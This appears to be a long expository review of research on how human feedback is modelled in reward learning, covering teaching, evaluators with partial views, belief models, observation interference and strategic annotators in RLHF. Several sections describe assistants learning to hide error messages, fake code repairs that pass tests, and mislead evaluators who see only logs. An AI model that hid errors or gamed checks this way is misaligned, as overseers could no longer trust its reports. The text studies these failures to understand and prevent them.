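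Teaching on the grid took almost no extra effort. Where a clear demonstration is harder to give, more people will probably just do the task, which favours the literal robot. Teaching also adds little if every sensible route crosses all the safe colours, because even a literal human then reveals them. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible, so their algorithm picks a varied set of environments before picking the feedback to give in each. They assume Boltzmann-rational feedback throughout and use software as the teacher, so their results show what good lessons could achieve but not what people would choose to teach.

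Harder subjects may lead teachers even further from the standard model. *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students* (Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of school geometry, which teaches that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, although this is not true in curved space. In the paper's simulations, the best teacher of a pupil with little capacity to learn sometimes picks a false but helpful example. Standard teaching models give such an example a probability of zero, so a learner that relied on them would rule out what the teacher was trying to convey. A person who thinks a robot is slow to learn might simplify in the same way, though the paper includes no experiment with people.

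Everyone on the grid also wanted the observer to get the right answer, but the woman who marks down a good joke wants fewer jokes and doesn't mind if the chatbot gets her taste wrong as a result. After one thumbs-down, a chatbot that interpreted her rating as teaching, using the formula from *Showing versus Doing* with α = 2, would assign an 88% probability to her preferring plain answers. A chatbot that interpreted the rating literally, with β = 1, would assign 73%.

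## Evaluators who judge by what they believe the AI did

People who rate an AI's work often see only part of it and have to guess the rest. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. A learner that assumes they saw everything will treat ratings based on guesses as if they were based on what the AI actually did.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the Boltzmann formula but change what it scores. An evaluator compares two runs of an AI system and sees only part of each, such as a log. Write o for what she sees of a run, s for everything that happened in it, and G(s) for its *return*, the total reward by her own standards. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. She scores the run by the return she expects under that belief:

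E[G | o] = Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

The probability that she prefers the first run is then

P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

If she sees everything, B puts all its weight on what really happened, and the formula reduces to the usual one. Unlike the card-sorting teacher's mistakes, which were about what the learner knew, her belief here is about what the AI did.

### Hiding an error message

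In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install CUDA, software for computing on Nvidia's graphics chips. It first installs the drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, which earns 10 if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The evaluator sees only the log, and the assistant can add a short command that discards error messages. A hidden failure is worse for her than an open one, because she doesn't know there is a problem to fix. Lang and colleagues don't specify the size of this extra penalty. Suppose it is 5, so a hidden failure loses 10.

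If a log shows only working drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, which makes the run worth 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which makes the run worth −9. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. A run with an open failure is worth −4. At β = 1, she therefore prefers a hidden failure to an open one 95% of the time. If she could see both runs in full, she would prefer the hidden failure less than 1% of the time.

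A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will train the assistant to produce runs that look good to her. The table compares the average value of three policies with how they look to evaluators who assign a hidden failure a probability of 20% or 80%.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True value | How it looks at 20% suspicion | How it looks at 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
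| 60% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 60% | Try CUDA, show errors | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 20% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 20% | Try CUDA, show errors | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −5 | 1.4 | −3.4 |

When CUDA is likely to install, the assistant should try installing it and show any errors. An evaluator with little suspicion teaches it to hide them instead, but with these rewards, she teaches it the right policy once her suspicion passes 50%.

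When installing CUDA will probably fail, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but it won't learn to do so however suspicious the evaluator is. A failed hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a better log, so a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping on average. Making the evaluator more suspicious only pushes the assistant from hidden attempts to open ones.

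### Looking better than the truth, and paying to look good

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the learned policy with the best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the learned policy looks at least as good to the evaluator and makes her overestimate its runs by more on average. The policy that hides errors does this in the first half of the table, where it is worth 3 and looks worth 6.2. In *overjustification*, the learned policy makes her underestimate its runs by less than the best policy does, but it is truly worse. This happens in the second half at 80% suspicion, where stopping is worth 1 but looks worth −7. The assistant therefore openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, which shows that it has nothing to hide.

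Trusting the assistant too much can also teach it the wrong behavior. In the paper's second example, the assistant can install NumPy, a Python library, after installing Python itself. By default the log shows only errors, so an empty log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it. A detailed log would show success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Suppose a success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, a detailed log subtracts 1, and the installation works 80% of the time. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log. If the evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that an empty log means success, the assistant learns to install nothing, because doing nothing looks worth 3.5 to her and never produces an error. If she thinks the chance is 30%, it learns to install NumPy with the detailed log.

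The main theorem covers a learner that has unlimited comparisons and wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. The theorem also assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. If the learned policy is then worse than the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The learned policy looks at least as good as the best one but is worth less, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the learned policy must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate or both.

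The theorem doesn't show how often the learned policy will be worse. Lang and colleagues also construct cases where the learned policy is the best one even though the evaluator overestimates it. They point to 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people who had little time to check the models' answers. These experiments support the prediction of deceptive inflation, but they don't test whether people weigh possible outcomes as the formula assumes.

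### If the learner knows what she believes

A learner that knew B could correct for it, which solves the problem in the NumPy example. The unambiguous logs let the learner infer the value of doing nothing. If the evaluator rates a silent log 1.5 above that value, and the learner knows she gives success a 30% probability, it can infer that a quiet success is worth 1.5/0.3 = 5 more than doing nothing.

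In the CUDA example, knowing B is not enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the values of success with messages off and with messages on, weighted by her belief. Suppose both are really worth 10, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that messages were off. A learner could value success at 14 with messages off and 9 with messages on, since 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 is also 10. With a 60% chance of success, this learner would have the assistant hide errors (5.4 against 4.4), although showing them is really better (5 against 3).

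Lang and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and the *ambiguity*, which contains every change to the rewards that, whatever the evaluator sees, averages to zero under her beliefs. More comparisons don't shrink it. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the learner's estimate of B causes only a limited error in the return function. In their simulations, allowing for the evaluator's beliefs could improve what the assistant learned, but the evaluator was a program whose beliefs were given to the learner.

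### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that people think in terms of features, since nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of a few thousand computer commands. Their example is a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

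A *human belief model* has four parts:

- a set of features that matter to the evaluator
- a function, called her *ontology*, that gives the true strength of each feature in each run
- a function that gives the strength she believes each feature has, based on what she saw
- any advance knowledge that limits which rewards the features could have

A run's return is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by that feature's reward. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the run had.

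In another of their examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code, and one valid piece contains a security flaw that she misses. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to her and a security flaw −10. Because she misses the flaw, she rates the piece at 2. A learner that assumes she saw the flaw will conclude that flaws don't matter. If the learner instead accounts for her mistake, it learns the value of valid code but nothing about flaws, so a reward function that favours flaws would fit her ratings equally well. If she then rates another valid piece at −8 because she notices its flaw, this learner can infer that a flaw lowers the value by 10, even if she still misses the first one.

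The theorem behind this is that an evaluator's ratings determine the return function if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of feature combinations she believed she saw. In practice, she has to notice every kind of problem at least some of the time. The learner can sometimes fill a gap with what it already knows. In an example about children's stories with four features, it needs a child's ratings of four suitable stories, but three are enough if it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

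The main theory assumes that people can state these ratings as exact numbers, so it leaves out the Boltzmann formula and its noise. Lang and Forré treat comparisons separately, and their guarantees for comparisons need an extra condition on the features.

### Borrowing the evaluator's blind spots from an AI model

Nobody can list a person's features or write down exactly what she believes about each run. Lang and Forré prove that a different model can still recover the correct return function if it leaves no ambiguity and *covers* hers, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that her model allows. A model covers hers whenever a fixed linear formula translates its features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes.

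They propose to get such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, the numbers it computes while it processes text or other data. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear combinations of these numbers. The method would have three steps:

1. Build a version of the AI model that represents each run as the evaluator understands it.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts her ratings from that version's internal numbers.
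3. Apply the same formula to the numbers of the full model, which has seen the whole run and understands it better than she does.

In the code example, the first version would have to leave out the flaw that the evaluator missed, and the full model would have to include it. The penalty estimated with the formula from the flaws she noticed could then also apply to those she didn't.

Lang and Forré suggest several ways to build the first version. If the evaluator's only limitation is missing information, the designer can show the AI model what she saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is never given the parts of a run that were hidden from her while it learns from her ratings. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it all, the designer could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator or fine-tune it to do so. The designer could also use an earlier,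 less capable version of the model, which might fail to understand the same things.

A weakness of the second approach is that a model told to think like an evaluator may answer like one and still represent the flaw internally. Other researchers have read from a model's internal numbers that a statement was true even when the model denied it. A formula fitted to such numbers could make the same mistake as a learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything.

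Lang and Forré prove that a covering model without ambiguity would be good enough. They did not test the conjecture that an AI model's internals can supply one. They suggest trying the method on software evaluators whose beliefs are known, to see whether it can work at all before anyone tries it on people.

### An assistant that hides things for the person's benefit

The assistant in the CUDA example hides errors because its training rewards appearances. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever hide anything. They use a version of the cooperative game in which each player may see only part of the state of the world. An action *interferes with observations* if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and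 the same immediate reward.

One example from Emmons and colleagues closely resembles the CUDA installation but has the opposite result. An assistant tries an installation that works half the time, and it can turn on logging first. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't, or she can do nothing. Without a log, the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only when it will work, and the two of them earn 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if the person knows everything the assistant knows and responds optimally.

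Emmons and colleagues also prove that in some games an assistant has good reason to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Without knowing this rule, she would learn less from the shortened list than from the full one, but if she knows it, she learns more, because she can tell which versions are compatible. They prove that when the person knows the assistant's whole policy and responds optimally, there is always a best solution that doesn't reduce what she can learn given that knowledge.

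The assistant may also hide something to find out what she wants. In one example, she chooses between two computers for a job. Both specialise in ordinary processors, so her choice won't reveal that she cares much more about whether a computer specialises in graphics chips. The assistant can mislabel one of the computers, watch what she picks and use the answer when it schedules later jobs for her. This works if she picks the option that looks better to her. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the two can talk freely.

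The remaining reason comes from Boltzmann rationality itself. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which identifies the better setting and its value, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. At β = 1, the setting she chooses is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

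The summary does better because the Boltzmann formula predicts more mistakes when less is at stake. With the manual, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. With the summary, she picks the worse setting 2% of the time in both cases. She therefore loses a little more with the summary when the stakes are high, but gains more than that when they are low.

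Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is a game in which the assistant must interfere for this reason, even though neither player has private information. In this example, however, the answer depends on β. At β = 0.1 the manual is better, averaging 2.60 against 2.39, so an assistant that overestimated her reliability would withhold information she could have used. Emmons and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include this effect, so the result is only as reliable as the Boltzmann model's account of careless mistakes.

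Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper who picks one of five products. She and the assistant each know different things about the products, and the assistant can hide some of them from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many wasted what she knew. They leave tests with real people to future work.

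### When the evaluator suspects concealment

All of these models can represent an evaluator's suspicion about what happened. In the CUDA example, her suspicion is the probability she assigns to a short log hiding a failure. But Lang and colleagues keep this probability fixed while the assistant learns. Once the assistant always tries CUDA and hides its failures, a log that shows only working drivers always means a hidden failure. An evaluator who noticed the pattern would raise her probability from 20% to 100%. With a 60% chance of success, hiding errors would then look worth 3, its true value, and showing them would score higher.

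Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly judges its average return correctly, but they call this case unrealistic. Emmons and colleagues show that an evaluator who is unsure of the policy can still form accurate beliefs if she starts with accurate odds for each possible policy. A real evaluator probably has a vaguer idea of what the assistant tends to do, and she may not revise it until well after the assistant's behaviour has changed.

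Suspicion can also change what she wants her feedback to achieve. So far, she has only estimated what the assistant did and rated that. She may also think about what her rating will teach it, which these papers mostly leave out. The extended formula can include both beliefs if the expected return takes the place of the reward:

P(o) ∝ exp(β·(E[G | o] + κ·V(o)))

Suppose the evaluator still thinks there is a 20% chance that the short log hides a failure. She values the short log at −1 and the open failure at −4. But she also thinks that choosing the short log would teach the assistant to hide errors, and she values the consequences of that choice at 5 less than those of choosing the open failure. With κ = 1 and β = 1, she picks the open failure 88% of the time, compared with 5% without this concern.

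If the learner has her 20% estimate of the chance of a hidden failure but no information about her motive, it must infer that the short log is worth −6 to her. It might infer that a hidden failure is worth −34 instead of −9, and the assistant will then avoid hiding errors, as she wanted. Or it might infer that stopping after the drivers is worth −5.25 instead of 1, and the assistant will then attempt installations that will probably fail. If the learner doesn't have her 20% estimate either, it can't distinguish her from someone who never thinks about the learner but puts the chance of a hidden failure at 70%.

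Thinking ahead doesn't always help the evaluator, even if she understands the learner perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that could describe a coding assistant. The assistant can give up, fake a repair that always passes the tests, or attempt a real one that usually passes. Only a real repair is worth anything to her, but she sees only whether the tests passed. If she favours passing runs, the assistant learns to fake repairs, because they pass more reliably. If she favours failing runs, it learns to give up. If she favours neither, attempting a real repair earns it no more reward than the other options.

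The evaluator would need to know more about what happened in each run. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about it. That would require a way to extract the system's internal account of what happened and put it in terms she understands, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

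## Annotators who try to steer a shared model

Many models serve thousands or millions of people who disagree about how the model should behave. The woman who marks down good jokes may share her chatbot with people who want more of them. Each person's ratings then change the answers everyone gets, so they all have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

Suppose three annotators (the people whose feedback trains a model) set how humorous a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 4 and 9. If they report honestly and the system averages their reports, the result is 5. The annotator who wants 2 can lower it to 4.33 by reporting 0. If all three know what the others want and think ahead, they will all misreport their preferences. The annotators who want 2, 4 and 9 will report 0, 2 and 10, which average to 4.

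If the system takes the median instead, honest reports give 4, and no one gains by exaggerating. The annotator who wants 2 still gets 4 if she reports 0, and gets a higher number if she reports more than 4. The one who wants 9 can't raise the result, and the one who wants 4 already has it.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt a classical test for this. The test is to hold the other reports fixed and list every result one person could bring about. The rule is strategyproof if reporting honestly always gets her the result she likes best on that list. When the others report 4 and 9, the annotator who wants 2 can move the median anywhere from 4 to 9, and she gets 4 if she reports honestly.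 She can move the average anywhere from 4.33 to 7.67, but she gets 5 if she reports honestly.

The median achieves this by ignoring how far away people are. It would be 4 whether the third annotator wanted 5 or 10.

### Ordinary RLHF as a vote

Annotators in RLHF usually compare answers instead of giving numerical scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when engineers fit one Bradley–Terry reward function to comparisons from people who disagree, it ranks answers by their *Borda score*, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The two rankings agree because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one, and predicted win rates rise with reward.

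People can manipulate Borda scores by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below an answer that has no chance of winning. Suppose five annotators compare a jokey answer, a plain one and a useless one. Three like the jokey answer best, two like the plain one best, and all five like the useless one least.

| Borda score | Jokey | Plain | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
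| The two who like plain answers claim to prefer useless ones to jokey ones | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A chatbot trained to give the top-scoring answer switches from the jokey answer to the plain one. The two annotators lose nothing by lying, because the useless answer still comes last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out this incentive in RLHF.

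Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote. Here the lie would then fail, since the jokey answer still beats each of the others by three votes to two. But a much older theorem about elections implies that majority voting can't be safe from such lies in every case.

### How one annotator can outweigh nine

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators who each label a fixed set of n comparisons. Each annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, with her own weights. An honest annotator labels according to the Boltzmann formula with her true weights, while a strategic one follows the same formula with false weights that she chooses. Her labels look exactly like those of an honest person with different tastes, so no statistical check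 on them could expose her. The goal is to learn the policy with the highest average value to the annotators.

They show that annotators can manipulate two existing methods. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the total value to everyone, using cautious estimates. Their example has two unnamed features, which I will call brevity and humour. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, and a brief one scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour. One annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about humour.

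| | Balanced answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the annotator who likes brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the annotator who likes humour | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the annotator who likes brevity pretends to dislike humour | 0.5 | 0.75 |

By lying, the annotator who likes brevity gets an answer worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5.

The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the policy under which the worst-off annotator does best. Suppose the second annotator now gives both features a weight of one half. If both annotators report honestly, the learner picks the balanced answer, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the annotator who likes brevity tells the same lie, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to her, so the learner switches to the brief answer, which is worth only 0.375 to the other annotator.

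The damage can be far worse. Suppose nine annotators care only about accuracy and a tenth cares only about humour, each with a weight of 1. One answer scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on humour. The other scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on humour and 0.99995 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, the learner picks the first answer, worth about 9 in total. But if the tenth annotator claims to give bullet points a weight of 9 and everything else 0, the second answer appears to be worth 8.9996, against 8.9991 for the first, so the learner picks the second. The true total falls from about 9 to 0.01, all of which goes to the annotator who lied. More data from the other nine wouldn't help, because the learner already has their exact weights.

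She doesn't even have to state a number. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, so she can appear to care nine times as much as the others by choosing more consistently. But the example depends on her being able to exaggerate this much. A learner that capped every weight at 1 would stop her, though it would also stop someone who really cared nine times as much from showing it.

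### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof RLHF algorithm must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy. Their proof turns such an algorithm into a voting rule and applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If at least three results are possible and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter. If chance is allowed, the rule can also mix dictatorships with rules that always choose between the same two options.

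Suppose ten people each have a personal favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, which is worth 0.99 to each of them, so choosing it would give a total of 9.9. Following one person's preference gives about 1, whether that person is fixed in advance or picked at random. If there are enough options, a rule that can only choose between two of them will usually miss the shared second choice too.

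The median escapes this theorem on the humour scale because the scale limits what people can want. Someone who wants 2 will never prefer 9 to 4. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtain a similar limit by assuming that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from her own comparisons, and work out a margin of error.
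2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and consider every median that the margins allow.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

In the bullet-point example, nine weights of 0 and one of 9 have a median of 0, so the lie achieves nothing. In general, the algorithm would be strategyproof if the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, because for each feature the policy depends only on whether the median is positive or negative. If the median is negative and an annotator's true weight is positive, she can't change the median's sign by reporting a larger positive weight.

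Real estimates are noisy, so the learner may get the sign of an honest annotator's weak preference wrong. She can gain a little by exaggerating that preference. This kind of exaggeration does no harm, because it makes the learner less likely to get the sign wrong. Ignoring smaller terms, her gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. The limit also depends on how well each annotator's comparisons cover all possible policies, since a lie might lead the learner to any of them.

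The upper bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one has two terms. The first scales as √(d/k), where k is the number of annotators, so it shrinks as annotators are added. The second scales as k·√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons from each annotator, so doubling the number of annotators requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant. That is hard to achieve for a public chatbot, where many people rate only a few answers.

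The proof also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many people there are. The algorithm would supply the feature even though removing it would do more good overall.

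The assumption about independent features matters too. Choosing between the balanced and brief answers means trading brevity against humour, and an annotator can then gain by lying even when the median is used. Suppose three annotators have weights for brevity and humour of (1.5, 0.6), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.6, which give the balanced answer a score of 0.55 and the brief answer 0.375. The annotator with a brevity weight of 1.5 slightly prefers the brief answer, and she can get it by reporting a humour weight of 0.

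### Payments and track records

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward function. The provider then maximises the total reported value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If a group has any preference between answers and finds every answer at least slightly valuable, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. Economists often use payments to make honest reporting worthwhile.

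Their remedy extends a standard scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, in which each group pays for the loss its report causes the others. In a simplified version, one department values plain answers at 3 more than jokey ones, and another values jokey answers at 5 more than plain ones. The model gives jokey answers, and the second department pays 3. If the first department claimed to value plain answers at 6 more, it would get them but pay 5 for something worth 3 to it.

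Sun and colleagues prove that their version makes honest reports the best choice for every group, and nearly the best when the reports contain errors. In their experiments with language models, groups could gain by lying when there were no payments, and the payments gave them a reason to be honest. The experiments don't show whether groups actually lie. Charging groups may be practical when they are business customers, but it would be hard for a company to charge people for clicking thumbs-down.

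A company could instead pay annotators for honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older "peer-prediction" schemes, which calculate payments for subjective answers that nobody can check. The simplest schemes pay people when their answers match, but this gives someone with unusual tastes a reason to answer as they expect the majority to. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model effort as well as honesty, because an annotator who isn't trying to steer the model may still answer carelessly.

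Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward. In each round, annotators state the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average. It later learns which answer customers preferred and updates each annotator's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α sets how heavily errors count against an annotator. An annotator who believes that customers have a 70% chance of preferring an answer expects a squared error of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100%. She therefore keeps more influence by answering honestly. Over many rounds, the system's average error approaches that of the best annotator.

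Hao and Duan also prove that the median is not truthful in their setting. The result differs from the humour example because their annotators want influence for its own sake. Each wants to be the person whose report the median selects, so they all converge on the same report whatever they believe. But people usually want influence so that they can use it. The model leaves out the possibility that an annotator builds up her weight with honest answers and then uses it to sway the one question she cares about. The method also depends on customers giving honest verdicts. Hao and Duan tested it only on simulated annotators with randomly generated preferences.

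### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules that need no payments. They prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each choice the model will face by a vote in which extra support for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. A vote records only which answer a person prefers, so she can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers it. One such rule picks an annotator at random for each question and answers as she would. A single model that answers with the right probabilities can have the same, or nearly the same, average effect, so a company doesn't have to run this lottery or store a model of each person.

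Ordinary RLHF turns out to be a rule of this kind if annotators never make mistakes and the model later faces the same mix of comparisons as in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model, once the reward function has been fitted, chooses between two answers with the fitted Boltzmann probabilities. Under that assumption, if the two annotators in the Borda example claimed to prefer useless answers to jokey ones, they would sometimes get useless answers. Lying helped them in the original example, where the model is trained hard enough to give only the top-scoring answer. That model never gives the useless answer, so the annotators lose nothing by claiming to prefer it.

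Noise in the labels also gives annotators an incentive to exaggerate. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, an annotator who honestly picks the better answer 73% of the time could gain by always picking it. With ten annotators, this would in effect make the chatbot give that answer 2.7 percentage points more often. If every annotator did this, each label would be a plain vote, and no one could gain by exaggerating further.

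Like the median, voting doesn't measure how much people care. If a small group strongly needs something that a large majority mildly dislikes, following a random person can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total value. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 annotators). Following a random person lost only a limited part of the highest possible total in these data, because such extreme conflicts did not arise. Some of the chatbot annotators still did worse than they would have with a model that chose answers at random, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest total value. The calculations assume that people's recorded choices were honest, so they measure how much value a strategyproof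 rule would lose but not how much lying it would prevent.

### Whether annotators really steer

All these remedies assume that annotators care what the model becomes, but paid annotators may not. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that used RLHF. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They gave annotators instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When hiring, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An annotator who pushed her own tastes would have risked losing the work. Her labels are evidence of what she thinks her employer wants, so the r in the Boltzmann formula is her guess at someone else's reward function.

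Evidence suggests that paid feedback contains many bad labels, but not that annotators mislabel on purpose. Fujisawa (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found substantial noise in a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, and removing the suspect labels improved the models trained on it. Carelessness, honest disagreement and steering could all produce such labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists strategic and ideological motives as possible causes but doesn't measure how common they are. Hao and Duan suggest that someone rating a language model's answers might give a 0 or a 10 to pull the overall score towards her own view, but they offer no data on whether people do this. Their other example, weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, doesn't involve language models.

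Members of the public who rate a chatbot they use have more reason than paid annotators to care how it behaves. But the papers cited here report no evidence that either group misreports to steer a shared model. The closest evidence comes from people who shape their own recommendations and from the ultimatum game, where people gave up money to make an AI fairer to strangers. Some people may also corrupt feedback to damage a model, but researchers usually study that separately.

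Each person's influence is also tiny when many people rate the same model. With a million annotators on the humour scale, reporting 0 instead of 2 would lower the average by 0.000002. Someone who calculated her advantage would hardly bother, but she might do it anyway if she wanted to make a point. To find out more, a company could average some users' scores and take the median of others', tell each group which method it uses, and compare how often the two groups give extreme scores.

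The models of steering also assume that people can work out exactly which report serves them best. This is as strong as the assumption it replaces, that people ignore the learner altogether. The people who trained the virtual dog kept wrong ideas about how it learned, and most participants in one ultimatum-game study skipped the explanation of how their choices would train the AI.

A strategyproof rule is easier for people, since they can tell the truth without calculating anything, but they have to know that it is the rule in use. Suppose the three annotators on the humour scale believe that the system averages their reports, and they report 0, 2 and 10, as they would if they all thought ahead. If the system instead takes the median, the result is 2, although honest reports would have given 4.

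## Changing how people answer instead of changing the model

Telling the annotators on the humour scale that the system used the median would have removed their reason to exaggerate. A designer can also teach people to answer in the way the learner assumes, but must first decide what people should compare. The Boltzmann formula predicts choices from values but doesn't specify which values people have in mind. Someone comparing two clips of a robot driving could judge what happened in each clip or how sensible the driving was.

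### What people compare in two clips

Most learners that use such clips assume that people add up the rewards collected in each one. This sum is the *partial return*, and it takes the place of r in the Boltzmann formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose *regret* instead, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best that the robot could have done. When every move has a predictable effect,

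regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards collected + best total still possible from the end)

This model replaces r in the Boltzmann formula with negative regret. Regret is close to the advantage function that COACH uses, but it compares each move with the best one available rather than with the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 point for landing on a coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination, which is six moves away. In one clip it drives three squares towards the destination. In the other it drives three squares the opposite way and lands on a coin at the end.

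| | Towards the destination | Towards the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards collected (partial return) | −3 | −2 |
| Best total still possible | 47 | 41 |
| Regret, given a best total of 44 from the start | 0 | 5 |

At β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the coin clip 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts they will prefer it less than 1% of the time.

A learner that assumes partial return also can't tell apart some reward functions with different best policies, however many comparisons of equal-length clips it gets. If we add 2 to every reward in the example, each move has a reward of 1 instead of -1. Both clips' totals rise by 6, so the partial-return model predicts the same answers as before, but the best plan is now to drive around forever and never arrive. Under the regret model the answers would change, because heading for the destination would now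 be a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons answered according to the regret model always reveal which policies are best.

They also tested which model describes people better. Workers on Mechanical Turk learned the rewards of a delivery game like this one and then compared pairs of short clips. The 50 who understood the game gave 1,812 usable answers. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return (lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69). The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%, so neither model predicted people well.

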